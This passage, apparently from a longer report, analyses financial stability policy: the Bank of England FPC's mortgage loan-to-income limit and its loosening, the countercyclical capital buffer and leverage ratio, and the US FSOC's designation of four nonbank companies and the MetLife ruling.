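The affordability test was the first part of the 2014 package to be withdrawn. The FPC consulted on the change in early 2022 and ended the test on 1 August. It reasoned that the flow limit did more to prevent a build-up of debt when house prices rose. The FCA's separate rules also already made lenders consider future rate increases, generally by allowing for a rise of at least 1 percentage point, so the FPC thought keeping both tests complicated the system for little extra protection.

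The argument was reasonable, but the timing was awkward because Bank Rate was already rising quickly. It went from 0.1% in late 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023. People who had borrowed in 2021 therefore saw a larger increase than the 3 points in the original test, although many had fixed their rates for several years. New borrowers no longer had the test as a separate safeguard, however much it had protected earlier ones.

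In November 2024 the FPC recommended a small change, that the flow limit apply only to lenders with more than £150 million of residential mortgage lending a year, up from £100 million. The threshold had not changed since 2014, so growth in the economy and in prices had gradually brought smaller lenders under the limit. The increase was in line with nominal GDP growth and raised the number of exempt lenders from about 70 to about 80. It took effect on 11 July 2025.

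The Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority's *Amendments to PRA Rulebook and FCA Guidance on the de minimis threshold* (2025) reports four responses to the consultation. Three respondents wanted a higher threshold, with suggestions of £200 million and £250 million, and one suggested abolishing it. The regulators declined, noting that the FPC had recommended £150 million and that they did not propose to implement a different figure. In practice they treated the recommendation much like an order, although they could legally have chosen another figure or explained why they would not act.

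Some respondents also wanted to remove the flow limit altogether, and others suggested exempting loans with long fixed-rate periods or combining loan-to-income and loan-to-value limits. The regulators passed these comments to the FPC, which was already considering whether anything stopped lenders from lending up to the limit.

That review led to a much larger change in the same week that the new threshold took effect. The FPC withdrew its recommendation and asked the regulators to let individual lenders exceed 15%, as long as the market as a whole remained consistent with that limit. Its reasons were that lenders differ in their appetite for large loans and that most keep a margin below the cap.

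The Prudential Regulation Authority immediately offered its firms a modification that exempted them from the cap, and the FCA offered individual guidance to the firms it covers, so lenders did not have to wait for new rules. In return, they had to supply projections and monthly data. The regulators published their permanent proposals in April 2026, and the consultation closed on 1 July.

Landlord Knowledge's *FCA and PRA scrap 15% high-LTI cap from 28 October* (2026) reports that the final policy was published on 14 October 2026 and took effect two weeks later. The permanent change took more than 15 months, compared with about three months for the original limit, but interim measures let lenders benefit from the loosening almost at once.

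### How the aggregate limit works

Suppose the market has two lenders, each making 10,000 loans a year. Lender A specialises in young professionals and wants to make 2,000 high-LTI loans, while Lender B makes 600. Under the old cap, A had to stop at 1,500, so high-LTI loans made up 2,100 of the market's 20,000, or 10.5%. Under the aggregate limit, A can make all 2,000. The total rises to 2,600, or 13%, and neither lender has to cut back.

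Suppose B doubles its high-LTI lending to 1,200. A's share is still 20% and B's is 12%, so the market is at 16%. Under the proposals of April 2026, the regulators could then tell every lender above 15% to close a fixed fraction of its gap above 15% each quarter. The consultation used one fifth as an example. At that rate, A's gap of 5 percentage points means its target drops by 1 point in the first quarter, 0.8 in the second and 0.64 in the third. B could increase its share, but only up to 15%.

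| Quarter after the announcement | Lender A's target | Lender B, if unchanged | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 12% | 16.0% |
| First | 19.0% | 12% | 15.5% |
| Second | 18.2% | 12% | 15.1% |
| Third | 17.6% | 12% | 14.8% |

After *n* quarters, A's remaining gap is 5 × 0.8ⁿ percentage points, which roughly halves every three quarters. Because lenders below 15% may not go above it, the market must eventually return close to the limit even if B uses its full allowance. Lenders furthest above 15% have to make the largest reductions, but no lender has to withdraw offers that customers have already accepted.

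The weak point is timing, because months can pass between a mortgage offer and its completion, and the data arrive later still. The Prudential Regulation Authority expected reductions to take about nine months to show up properly in the figures. In the example, A would already have brought the market below 15% by the time regulators could see the result. In a real boom, regulators might also be slow to notice the overshoot.

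The final policy keeps the basic approach. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios*, the regulators calculate the market-wide share every quarter, and the PRA publishes it along with the number of mortgages covered. The consultation proposed measuring lending in separate quarters because a rolling average would lag and could make firms cut lending too much. Landlord Knowledge, a trade site, describes the final measure as a rolling four-quarter one, so either the regulators changed the proposal or the site misreported it.

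The more important difference seems to be that the old cap worked automatically. A lender approaching 15% had to slow its high loan-to-income lending whether or not officials thought the market was overheating. Now regulators must judge that the market has gone too far and will not correct itself, then choose how fast lenders should adjust. They can wait if they expect an overshoot to last only one quarter. That flexibility makes sense for a volatile figure, but it again leaves room for inaction bias. To act, officials would have to tell lenders to turn away first-time buyers during a housing boom, probably over the objections of the industry and the government.

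Individual lenders also have less reason to restrain their high loan-to-income lending. Each one gains from using the unused part of the limit early, but if the limit is reached, all lenders above 15% bear the consequences. The proposals tried to address this by requiring lenders above 15% to have effective board oversight and be ready to reduce their share. The PRA's cost-benefit panel raised the possibility that lenders would also hesitate to build a business they could soon have to shrink.

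### How much further to go

The main argument for loosening the limit is that it would help more people buy homes. People who can afford the monthly payments, but have modest incomes relative to local house prices, may need to borrow more than 4.5 times what they earn. First-time buyers took out 54% of high-LTI loans in the second quarter of 2025. The PRA also expected loosening to benefit building societies in particular, since mortgages are their core business, and to increase competition by letting lenders specialise. Nationwide, one of the largest lenders, welcomed the 2025 change and argued that it would also boost housebuilding.

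Some of these benefits are uncertain. If buyers can borrow more but builders cannot supply more homes, part of the extra borrowing goes into higher prices. The FCA, which supported the change, acknowledged that constraints beyond its control would limit the effect on housebuilding. It also accepted that households with more debt might have less to spend in a downturn, which was the FPC's original reason for the limit.

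The pressure to loosen the rules extended beyond the aggregate limit. On 28 October 2026, the day the new rules reportedly took effect, Chancellor John Healey sent the FPC his annual recommendations. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) asks the committee to help more people buy homes without putting financial stability at risk, and to examine how the high-LTI lending rules could contribute. Within days, The Business Times' *Bank of England may raise high-risk mortgage threshold* carried a Financial Times report that the FPC was examining an increase in the threshold from 4.5 to 5 times income.

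Under the change, loans between 4.5 and 5 times income would no longer count towards the 15%, so lenders could make as many of them as their other rules allowed. A lender could offer the borrower on £40,000 up to £200,000 without using any of its allowance. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, estimated that the change would free capacity equal to 7% of new mortgages, or about 60,000 loans a year at the PRA's estimate of the market's size. LBC's *Bank of England considering mortgages worth five times your salary* quotes UK Finance's claim that this would help first-time buyers without materially increasing defaults.

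UK Finance represents the lenders that would make the loans, so its estimate deserves some caution. Even if defaults did not rise, that would not resolve the FPC's main concern, which was borrowers who keep paying but cut their spending. If the market share is still near the 9% in the PRA's analysis, lenders already have a lot of unused room under the limit. Affordability checks may be stopping more buyers than the flow limit is, in which case moving the threshold would not help buyers much. The quarterly figures should make this easier to judge, and it would be sensible to collect several before changing the limit again.

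Conditions in late 2026 were also a reason to wait before raising the threshold. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, found households resilient overall but warned that higher interest rates and living costs were reducing some families' financial headroom. High rates make large loans hard to afford, so a higher threshold might have little effect until rates fell and demand picked up. By then the FPC would have given up some of the limit's protection, and restoring it would mean refusing loans that borrowers had come to expect.

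## UK bank capital: a buffer the committee sets and a ratio it directed

The FPC has used its strongest powers on bank capital. It sets the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) itself and has changed the rate eight times since June 2014. In 2015 it issued its first direction, ordering the PRA to impose a leverage ratio on the largest banks. Both measures produced binding requirements, but shocks twice led the committee to cancel a buffer increase before it took effect.

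### How the buffer works

The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) dates from Basel III, the 2010 international agreement on bank capital. The FPC decides the UK rate every quarter, according to the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer*. Banks must meet the requirement with common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. The rate is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's assets scaled by risk. A £100,000 business loan might count in full, while a mortgage of the same size might count as £20,000.

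Suppose a bank has £200bn of UK risk-weighted assets. At a UK rate of 1%, its buffer is £2bn. If it also has £50bn of risk-weighted assets in a country where the rate is zero, its own rate is the average of the two rates weighted by exposure, or 0.8%. Its buffer is then 0.8% of £250bn, which is still £2bn.

If a recession then costs the bank £1.5bn and it has no capital to spare, it must use its buffer, which triggers automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. Most boards want to avoid these limits and may cut lending instead. If the FPC lowers the rate to zero, the bank can take the loss without triggering the limits.

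A bank without losses could use the £2bn to lend more. If its other capital requirements come to 10% of risk-weighted assets, £2bn supports another £20bn of business loans weighted at 100%, or £100bn of mortgages weighted at 20%. Official estimates of how much lending a capital cut makes possible depend heavily on assumptions like these.

Banks normally have 12 months to meet an increase in the buffer rate, but a cut can take effect immediately. When the FPC cuts the rate, it must also publish a period during which it expects no increase. Banks would have little reason to use the released capital if they expected to have to replace it soon.

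Under the international guide, the suggested buffer depends on the credit-to-GDP gap. It is zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less and rises in a straight line to 2.5% when the gap reaches 10 points, so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25%. The UK's gap was strongly negative in 2014, partly because the lending boom before the crisis had pulled the trend up to an unsustainable level. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meeting 26 September 2014* (2014) explains that the committee therefore declined to follow the guide mechanically and also looked at banks' resilience, debt levels and credit conditions.

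### The UK rate since 2014

| Decision | New rate | Main reason | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 0% | First setting; credit still weak | At once |
| March 2016 | 0.5% | Risks no longer subdued after the crisis | Never (due March 2017) |
| July 2016 | 0% | Brexit referendum | At once |
| June 2017 | 0.5% | Risks at a standard level | June 2018 |
| November 2017 | 1% | Second step of the same increase | November 2018 |
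| December 2019 | 2% | Higher rate for normal times | Never (due December 2020) |
| March 2020 | 0% | Covid-19 | At once |
| December 2021 | 1% | Recovery from the pandemic | December 2022 |
| July 2022 | 2% | Return to the normal rate | July 2023 |

The rate was still 2% in November 2026.

The FPC made the first increase in March 2016 (Bank of England, *Record of Financial Policy Committee Meeting Held on 23 March 2016*, 2016) and cancelled it less than four months later, before banks had to meet the higher requirement. The cancellation meant that banks no longer needed to build up capital for it while the economy was under strain.

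When the committee began raising the buffer rate again in June 2017, it chose to do so in two steps because the outlook for bank profits was weak. It said it expected to raise the rate to 1% that November, and repeated that it would cut the rate if a shock threatened lending, according to FXStreet's *BOE FSR* (2017). Banks therefore knew the likely path well in advance. But no UK buffer took effect until June 2018, four years after the committee's first decision on the rate.

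In December 2019 the FPC made a different kind of change. It raised the rate it considered neutral from 1% to 2%, while the PRA reduced other requirements so that banks' overall capacity to absorb losses stayed about the same. The aim was to turn part of a fixed requirement into one that the committee could release. The change also offers some protection against inaction bias. If the rate is already 2% in ordinary times, that protection is in place even if the committee fails to recognise a boom and tighten policy during it.

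Covid-19 arrived before the planned increase to 2% took effect, and on 11 March 2020 the FPC cancelled it and cut the rate from 1% to zero. That June it still expected to keep the rate at zero until at least March 2021 (LexBlog, 2020), and said the pace of any later increase would depend on how much capital banks had lost and how easily they could rebuild it while continuing to lend. It did not announce an increase until December 2021.

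The cut seems to have helped. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Mathur and colleagues, which found that banks whose requirements fell the most tightened lending conditions less and were less likely to take other defensive steps. Comparing banks helps separate the effect of the cut from that of government loan guarantees and low interest rates, which were supporting lending across the country, but it cannot show how much total lending would have fallen without the cut.

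Weaker evidence suggests that investors believe the buffer is usable. At a Bank event summarised in EIN Presswire's *FPC review of UK bank capital*, participants noted that UK banks kept less capital above their requirements than banks in countries with a lower normal CCyB rate. One interpretation was that markets expected UK banks to be able to use about 1.2 percentage points more of their buffers in a crisis than other European banks. But boards had little tolerance for breaching a requirement, and investors compared each bank's capital with its peers'. A bank might therefore hold on to capital after the FPC had released the buffer.

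### The same buffer in the US and the EU

In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets the CCyB for the largest banks, and FSOC has no vote on it. By the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve had never raised the rate above zero. Its policy, adopted in 2016, is to activate the buffer when risks are meaningfully above normal, so zero is the default. In March 2019 the board voted to keep the rate at zero. Governor Lael Brainard dissented, arguing that large banks should build up the buffer while the economy was strong.

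The Federal Reserve therefore had no CCyB to release in March 2020. Instead, it encouraged banks to use their other buffers and temporarily excluded US government bonds and central bank reserves from its leverage requirement for large banks. It had to loosen rules meant to be permanent, whereas the FPC could release the CCyB, which is designed to be loosened under stress. Having no CCyB to release does not prove that American banks had too little capital, since some of their permanent requirements were high.

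In the EU, national authorities set the buffer rate, and the ECB can impose a higher one on banks in countries where it shares supervision. The ESRB's role is limited to guidance on setting rates, published in 2014, which covers the use of the credit gap. Rates varied widely when the pandemic began. Sweden had a 2.5% buffer in force, Germany had announced one of 0.25% that banks did not yet have to meet, and Italy's rate was zero. The cross-country studies address whether countries with stronger councils use the buffer more.

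National rates also need cooperation to work. If Sweden raised its rate only for Swedish banks, a British bank could make the same loans in Sweden with less capital. In September 2014 the FPC recognised the 1% rates that Sweden and Norway had set, although European law did not require this until 2016. UK banks therefore had to apply those rates to their lending in the two countries from October 2015, while the UK's own rate was zero.

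### Ordering a leverage ratio

Risk weights can be wrong. Before 2008, banks held very little capital against mortgage securities that their models rated as safe. A leverage ratio limits the damage from such errors because it does not use risk weights.

For example, a lender with £100bn of mortgages, all with a 20% risk weight, has risk-weighted assets of £20bn. It would need £2.6bn of capital under a risk-weighted requirement of 13% and £3.25bn under a leverage requirement of 3.25%, and it has to meet the higher figure. At these percentages, the leverage requirement is stricter whenever the average risk weight is below 25% (3.25 divided by 13). It therefore matters most to lenders with many low-risk assets, such as building societies.

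In 2013 the Chancellor asked the FPC what powers it needed over the leverage ratio, and the committee published its review the next year. The Building Societies Association, whose members worried about the effect on mortgage lending, cautiously welcomed the review in *Leverage Ratio framework less draconian than feared*. It objected to the proposed restrictions on which kinds of capital would count, but pointed out that the largest firms were already expected to meet a 3% ratio. In February 2015 the government accepted the FPC's proposals in full. Until then, the committee could only recommend such a policy, according to *Government confirms new powers for Bank of England* (2015).

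The power came into force in April 2015 and the FPC used it in July. It directed the PRA to require major banks and building societies to hold capital of at least 3% of their exposures, plus an extra amount for systemically important firms and another linked to the CCyB. A separate recommendation covered the types of capital banks could use. The PRA consulted on draft rules that summer and published the final ones in December. The rules took effect on 1 January 2016, six months after the direction and between two and three years after the Chancellor's request. Most of the time after the request went into designing the framework and obtaining the power.

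### Two directions in more than a decade

As far as the published record shows, the FPC has used its power of direction twice, both times to set the leverage ratio. It issued the original direction in 2015 and a revised one in 2021, after a review of the framework. (The count is one if the second is treated as an amendment to the first.) In 2017 the committee made a major change to the ratio by recommendation instead, excluding central bank reserves and raising the minimum to 3.25% to compensate.

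The low number of directions could mean that the committee is reluctant to give orders, or that regulators comply because they know it could issue one. Neither explanation fits the 2015 case well, because the PRA had already expected the largest banks to meet a 3% ratio, so no regulator had to back down. There is no public case of the PRA or FCA refusing an FPC recommendation and then giving way, though a threat that worked in private would not appear in the record.

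As with the mortgage limit, the regulators' seats on the committee are probably a better explanation than fear of a direction. The power to direct therefore matters less in ordinary times, but it could still be useful. If a future PRA chief executive disagreed with the rest of the committee, or the FCA put a measure off because it had other priorities, the FPC could settle the matter with a direction.

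A count of directions also leaves out much of the FPC's use of its hard powers. The committee has set the CCyB rate about 50 times, including the many quarters in which it left the rate unchanged.

### Lower capital requirements, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Bank announced its first review of the overall level of bank capital since 2019 (Ritchie and Surane, *BOE to review bank capital rules for first time since 2019*, Bloomberg). That December the FPC lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital across the banking system from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. Tier 1 capital is common equity plus certain instruments that can absorb losses while a bank is still operating. The benchmark is not binding, according to a legal note on Mondaq, but it strongly influences the requirements that the PRA sets for individual banks.

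The committee's reasons were that banks' assets had become less risky on average, some banks had become less important to the system, and regulators had improved how they measured risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of December 2025 argued that the lower benchmark should give banks more confidence to lend. But in a letter to the Chancellor that month, Governor Andrew Bailey (2025) warned that materially lower requirements could significantly reduce GDP in the long run.

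Supporters of lower capital argued that banks had come through recent shocks well and passed the Bank's stress tests. They expected borrowing to become cheaper for households and businesses. Critics noted that 13% was towards the lower end of academic estimates of the best level of capital and that global risks were rising. Some also doubted the assumption that authorities could wind up a failing bank in an orderly way, because governments abroad had recently intervened outside the formal procedures.

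The new benchmark mostly reflected changes already under way in actual requirements, so several respondents expected it to have little effect by itself. The 2026 reforms could matter more. In July the FPC and PRA proposed loosening the leverage ratio, which was now the stricter rule for three of the seven major UK banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England announces plan to relax bank capital requirements* (2026). The higher neutral CCyB rate was part of the problem. The PRA had offset that change in the risk-weighted rules, but nobody had made an equivalent adjustment to the leverage ratio, so its countercyclical part rose with the CCyB.

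The effect on a domestic bank with a 1% systemic buffer, all of whose lending is in the UK, would look like this:

| Part of the leverage requirement | Existing framework | Proposed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3.25% | 3% |
| General buffer, releasable | None | 0.25% |
| Systemic buffer | 35% of 1% = 0.35% | 50% of 1% = 0.5% |
| Countercyclical part | 35% of 2% = 0.7% | Removed |
| Total | 4.3% | 3.75% |

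The Bank estimated a much smaller average reduction for large banks, about 0.2 percentage points, after allowing for the capital they also need to pass its stress test. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks, welcomed the plan but complained of "gold-plating" in the UK rules. Some FPC members worried that the plan would encourage more borrowing in financial markets. Banks lend heavily to hedge funds against government bonds, and because this lending has low risk weights, the leverage ratio is one of the main limits on it. The committee agreed to examine this risk before consulting on the package.

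In an October 2026 letter, the Chancellor asked for the reforms as quickly as possible. HM Treasury also expected further proposals on overlapping requirements for domestic lending. The FPC had already promised to report on those overlaps, but the letter clearly added pressure.

Under plans announced on 26 November, the PRA would consult on reducing an extra capital requirement for banks whose lending is concentrated in one country, because stress tests had not shown that large domestic lenders were more exposed to a downturn. Portfolio's *Lazítást jelentett be a bankoknak a Bank of England* (2026), a Hungarian news report, puts the average reduction at 0.3 percentage points for large banks and 0.6 points for the largest domestic ones. The committee expected this reduction and the leverage changes together to lower requirements by about 0.5 points and free £175bn of lending capacity.

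Lending is unlikely to rise by anything like £175bn. The Bank of England had concluded in July that capital was not a material constraint on lending overall, and some respondents to its review expected banks to pay out the money to shareholders instead. The timing is also uncomfortable, because the Bank warned in the same November report of a greater danger that several weaknesses in the financial system would cause trouble at the same time.

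The FPC kept the CCyB at 2%, so it could still release that buffer in a crisis. It also rejected the industry's calls for larger cuts. According to Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026), a Turkish news report, the Bank said going further would weaken banks' ability to absorb shocks and put long-term growth at risk. Shares in NatWest, Lloyds and Barclays rose by about 3% that day, as one would expect whether the banks used the capital for loans or for dividends.

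## FSOC's designation of four nonbank companies, 2013 to 2018

FSOC designated four nonbank companies for Federal Reserve supervision in 2013 and 2014: the insurers AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. By late October 2018, none was still designated. There is no public record of FSOC starting the designation process for any other company since 2014.

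### The legal test

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act covers companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or have at least 85% of their assets in them. FSOC can designate one of these companies if its "material financial distress", or the nature, size or mix of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. Judge Rosemary Collyer notes in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) that FSOC relied only on possible distress when it designated MetLife.

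Congress did not specify how likely the distress had to be, or how much damage amounted to a threat. Much of the later argument over designation has been about these two gaps.

The Act requires the council to consider ten factors. Several concern the company's funding, such as how much it has borrowed and how much it relies on short-term debt. Others concern its ties to the rest of the economy, including its dealings with large banks and its importance as a lender to households, businesses and governments. The council must also consider whether the company owns its assets or manages them for other people, and how much regulation it already faces. The Act lets the council add any other "risk-related" factor it thinks appropriate, but does not list the cost of designation.

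In the designation rules it completed in April 2012, FSOC grouped the factors into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over the company's services) indicate how much its distress would harm others. Leverage, liquidity and existing supervision indicate how vulnerable the company is to distress. For example, a lender that has to refinance its debt every month is more vulnerable than an insurer whose customers cannot withdraw their money for years.

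The guidance attached to those rules described three ways the harm could spread. The company's lenders and trading partners could suffer large losses. The company could also sell assets so quickly that prices fell for other owners, or stop providing a service the economy depended on.

### From screening to a vote

The 2012 guidance divided the council's review into three stages. The council first applied six simple measures to a broad group of companies: total assets, total debt, leverage, short-term debt, derivative liabilities, and the volume of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if the company defaults. It then studied the companies that stood out, using public information and data from their regulators. At the time of the MetLife case, a company did not know it was under review until the third stage, when the council notified it and requested information. The council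 could then vote to propose a designation, and the company could ask for a hearing before the members took a final vote.

MetLife learned on 16 July 2013 that it had reached the third stage. Over about the next year, FSOC staff met its representatives 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. The council voted to propose a designation on 4 September 2014, held a hearing on 3 November, and designated MetLife on 18 December by nine votes to one. The council's written explanation was about 300 pages long.

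A designated company has 30 days to sue, either in Washington or in the federal district where it has its head office. The court can rescind the designation only if the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means that the council failed to examine the relevant facts or to explain itself rationally. The court cannot decide for itself whether the company is dangerous.

FSOC must also reconsider each designation at least once a year, and can end it by a two-thirds vote, the same vote required to designate a company. The Congressional Research Service points out that the annual review gives companies a reason to become safer, but also lets new members reverse their predecessors' decisions about a company that has not changed.

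### How the four designations ended

| Company | Designated | Designation ended | Time designated | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 9 July 2013 | 29 September 2017 | About 4 years | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | 9 July 2013 | 29 June 2016 | About 3 years | FSOC vote, after the company had shrunk |
| Prudential Financial | 20 September 2013 | 17 October 2018 | About 5 years | FSOC vote |
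| MetLife | 18 December 2014 | 30 March 2016 | About 15 months | Court ruling |

The council's reasons for releasing GE Capital are easy to follow, because the company had sold most of the assets that had made it appear risky. The decisions to release AIG and Prudential are harder to assess. FSOC heavily redacted the public versions of its detailed reports on each release, and the remaining data did not clearly support its claim that the two insurers no longer posed a systemic risk. Some of the votes to designate companies and some of the votes to release them were not unanimous.

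Prudential is the most awkward case. According to the Congressional Research Service, its total assets grew between 2013 and 2018, and much of the readable evidence in FSOC's 66-page explanation weighed against the conclusion that the company had become less important to the system. A company can grow and still become less dangerous, for example by replacing short-term debt with long-term debt, but outsiders could not check whether this had happened. They could reasonably suspect that Prudential's release owed more to changes in the council's membership than to changes at the company, since AIG and Prudential were both released after the change of administration in 2017.

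### The MetLife judgment

MetLife was the only one of the four companies to sue. Many people had expected it to lose, according to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

MetLife first argued that it was not eligible for designation. More than 30% of its assets and 25% of its revenue were outside the United States, and it said that foreign insurance did not count as a financial activity under the law. Collyer rejected this argument. FSOC had pointed out that when MetLife sought financial holding company status in 2000, it told the Federal Reserve that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were engaged in financial activities.

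MetLife won on two other grounds. The first was that FSOC had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. In 2012 the council had said it would use leverage, liquidity and existing supervision to assess a company's vulnerability to distress, but for MetLife it assumed that the distress had occurred and examined only the consequences. Collyer found that it had also abandoned its definition of a threat to stability, which was an impairment of the financial system bad enough to "inflict significant damage on the broader economy". An agency can change its policy if it explains why, but FSOC denied having changed its policy.

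The other ground was that FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court had faulted a regulator for ignoring the cost of a rule. *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, by Dechert, a law firm that represented a business group backing MetLife, summarises the exchange. FSOC argued that cost was not a "risk-related" factor because it did not affect whether the company's distress could threaten stability. The judge replied that if FSOC ignores costs, it cannot know whether a designation does more harm than good, and therefore whether it is reasonable.

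Supporters of designation have a good argument that FSOC did not need to assess the likelihood of distress. The law refers to distress that "could" pose a threat, which suggests that the council should assume the distress and ask what would follow. Large financial companies usually look sound until shortly before they fail, so a council that had to show that failure was likely would generally act too late. But this does not fully answer the judgment, because Collyer was holding FSOC to its own published guidance. The council could have avoided the problem by rewriting that guidance first.

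Showing exactly how trouble at one company would damage the economy is harder. Treasury staff's summary of the ruling, in minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2025), includes the criticism that FSOC had failed to specify and quantify this link. Figures would make a designation easier to check, but contagion depends on how frightened lenders behave, and strictly requiring figures would favour companies whose failure has no precedent.

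FSOC could defend leaving out the costs to MetLife because the Federal Reserve had not yet written any special standards for the company, so nobody knew what they would cost. The council argued that Congress had expected some designations to come before the standards. It had also made its decision in December 2014, before the Supreme Court ruled in the environmental case. But the missing standards made the benefits just as uncertain, and FSOC had counted those, so Collyer was right to find its approach inconsistent.

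The Obama administration announced an appeal as soon as the court unsealed the opinion on 7 April 2016. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling (Lambert 2016, *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*). The appeals court paused the case in May 2017, after the change of administration, and the government and MetLife agreed to end it on 18 January 2018, according to Law360's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight*.

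No higher court has therefore decided whether FSOC must consider cost. A ruling by one district judge does not bind other judges, but any company FSOC designated in future would cite it, and the council's lawyers have to plan for that.

### What designation required of the companies

Once FSOC has designated a company, the Federal Reserve is supposed to set special standards for it, which must cover capital and leverage, liquidity, risk management, large exposures to single counterparties, and a plan for winding the company up if it fails. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve proposed such standards but never finalised them for designated nonbanks, so they never applied to any of the four. Both sides in the MetLife case agreed that no such standards existed for MetLife when FSOC designated it.

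The difficulty was partly technical, because the Federal Reserve mainly regulates banks and struggled to adapt bank rules to companies with other business models. An insurer's main debts are promises to policyholders, often due decades later, so rules designed for banks, which can lose their deposits in a week, do not suit insurers well. The law allows the Federal Reserve to tailor the standards to each company or type of company, but until it had done so, it could not explain clearly what the extra regulation would achieve. This made designation harder to defend.

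This left designation with only a few binding effects. The companies had to accept Federal Reserve supervision, FSOC could require regular information from them, and designated companies help fund the council and its research office through a fee. Designation was stronger than a warning in an annual report, but much weaker than the FPC's direction on the UK leverage ratio, which led to a specific capital requirement within six months.

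GE Capital's restructuring suggests that designation could change a company's behaviour. Before FSOC released it from designation, the company sold $272bn of assets, cut its use of short-term funding by 86% and reorganised its corporate structure. Short-term funding is one of the factors FSOC must consider, and the annual review offered the company a way out of supervision if it changed enough. Steven Mnuchin, who was Treasury Secretary when FSOC released AIG and Prudential, said in 2019 that designation had encouraged all the companies to reduce their risks.

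Mnuchin had a reason to say so, since he was explaining why it was good that no company was still designated. There is also no way to tell what GE would have done without designation. Selling $272bn of assets is a drastic way to escape a supervisor, so the parent company probably had commercial reasons to leave lending as well. The other companies did not follow GE Capital's example; MetLife went to court and Prudential grew. Designation probably gave GE Capital a further reason to shrink and influenced what it cut first, but one company out of four is weak evidence that the power works in general.

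### Guidance from 2012 to 2026

The law contains few procedural requirements, so most of the detail is in guidance that the council can rewrite. It has done this twice since 2012, each time after a change of administration, and in March 2026 it proposed a third rewrite.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to regulate the activity first | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No | Yes | No | Yes |
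| Assess likelihood of distress | Disputed in the MetLife case | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy | Conditions that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy |

The 2019 version made designation a last resort. It committed FSOC to the two analyses that Collyer had found missing, and it raised the level of damage that counted as a threat. FSOC would also give each designated company an "off-ramp" by explaining how it could reduce its risks enough to be released.

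Under President Biden, the council removed what it called "unwarranted hurdles" to designation in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), which took effect on 16 January 2024. By dropping the likelihood assessment openly, in new guidance, FSOC dealt with the complaint that it had ignored its own rules. Dropping the cost-benefit analysis was legally riskier, because Collyer's ruling on cost had relied on a Supreme Court case as well as the council's own promises. This remains untested because FSOC has not designated a company under the 2023 guidance.

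The council voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to propose returning to most of the 2019 approach, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), the council would first examine what could trigger the risk from an activity, how it would spread, how it would affect the financial system and whether it could seriously damage the economy. It would then work with the responsible regulators, mostly informally. FSOC would consider designating a company only if this work did not adequately address the risk.

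Under the proposal's new provisions, FSOC could write to an agency about a risk and ask it to reply within a set time with the action it planned to take. Before designating a company, rather than afterward, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat. The council would also treat regulation that holds back economic growth as a possible risk to financial stability.

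The cost-benefit test could matter most. FSOC would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, including costs to the wider economy. Suppose a company's collapse would cost the economy $500bn, and Federal Reserve supervision would cut the annual chance of collapse from 1% to 0.8%. The expected benefit is 0.2% of $500bn, or $1bn a year. If supervision costs $300m a year, the company should be designated. But if the chance of collapse is only 0.1% and supervision again cuts it by a fifth, the benefit falls to $100m a year and the company fails the test.

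Nobody can reliably tell whether a large insurer has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of distress. The proposal partly allows for this uncertainty. When FSOC assessed the likelihood of distress, it would assume a weak economy and stress across the financial industry. It would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely, and it could use qualitative evidence if it lacked good numbers. It would still have to defend its estimate, probably in court, against a company with an incentive to argue for a lower one.

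*Back to the Future* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, concludes that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). Its members have an interest in the outcome because FSOC once considered designating asset managers, though it dropped the idea, reportedly after opposition from the industry and the SEC.

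As far as the published record shows, the proposal is not yet final and the 2023 version is still in force. Public comments closed on 14 May, and the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's July meeting says that work on finalising the guidance would continue. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers the next meeting, on 29 September, mentions votes on a budget and on minutes but none on the guidance.

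A future council could undo the new guidance in turn. Congress could make part of it last longer by writing it into law. In September 2025, a House committee considered H.R. 3682, a bill that would require FSOC, before designating a company, to check whether any other action could reduce the risk.

### Why designation stopped

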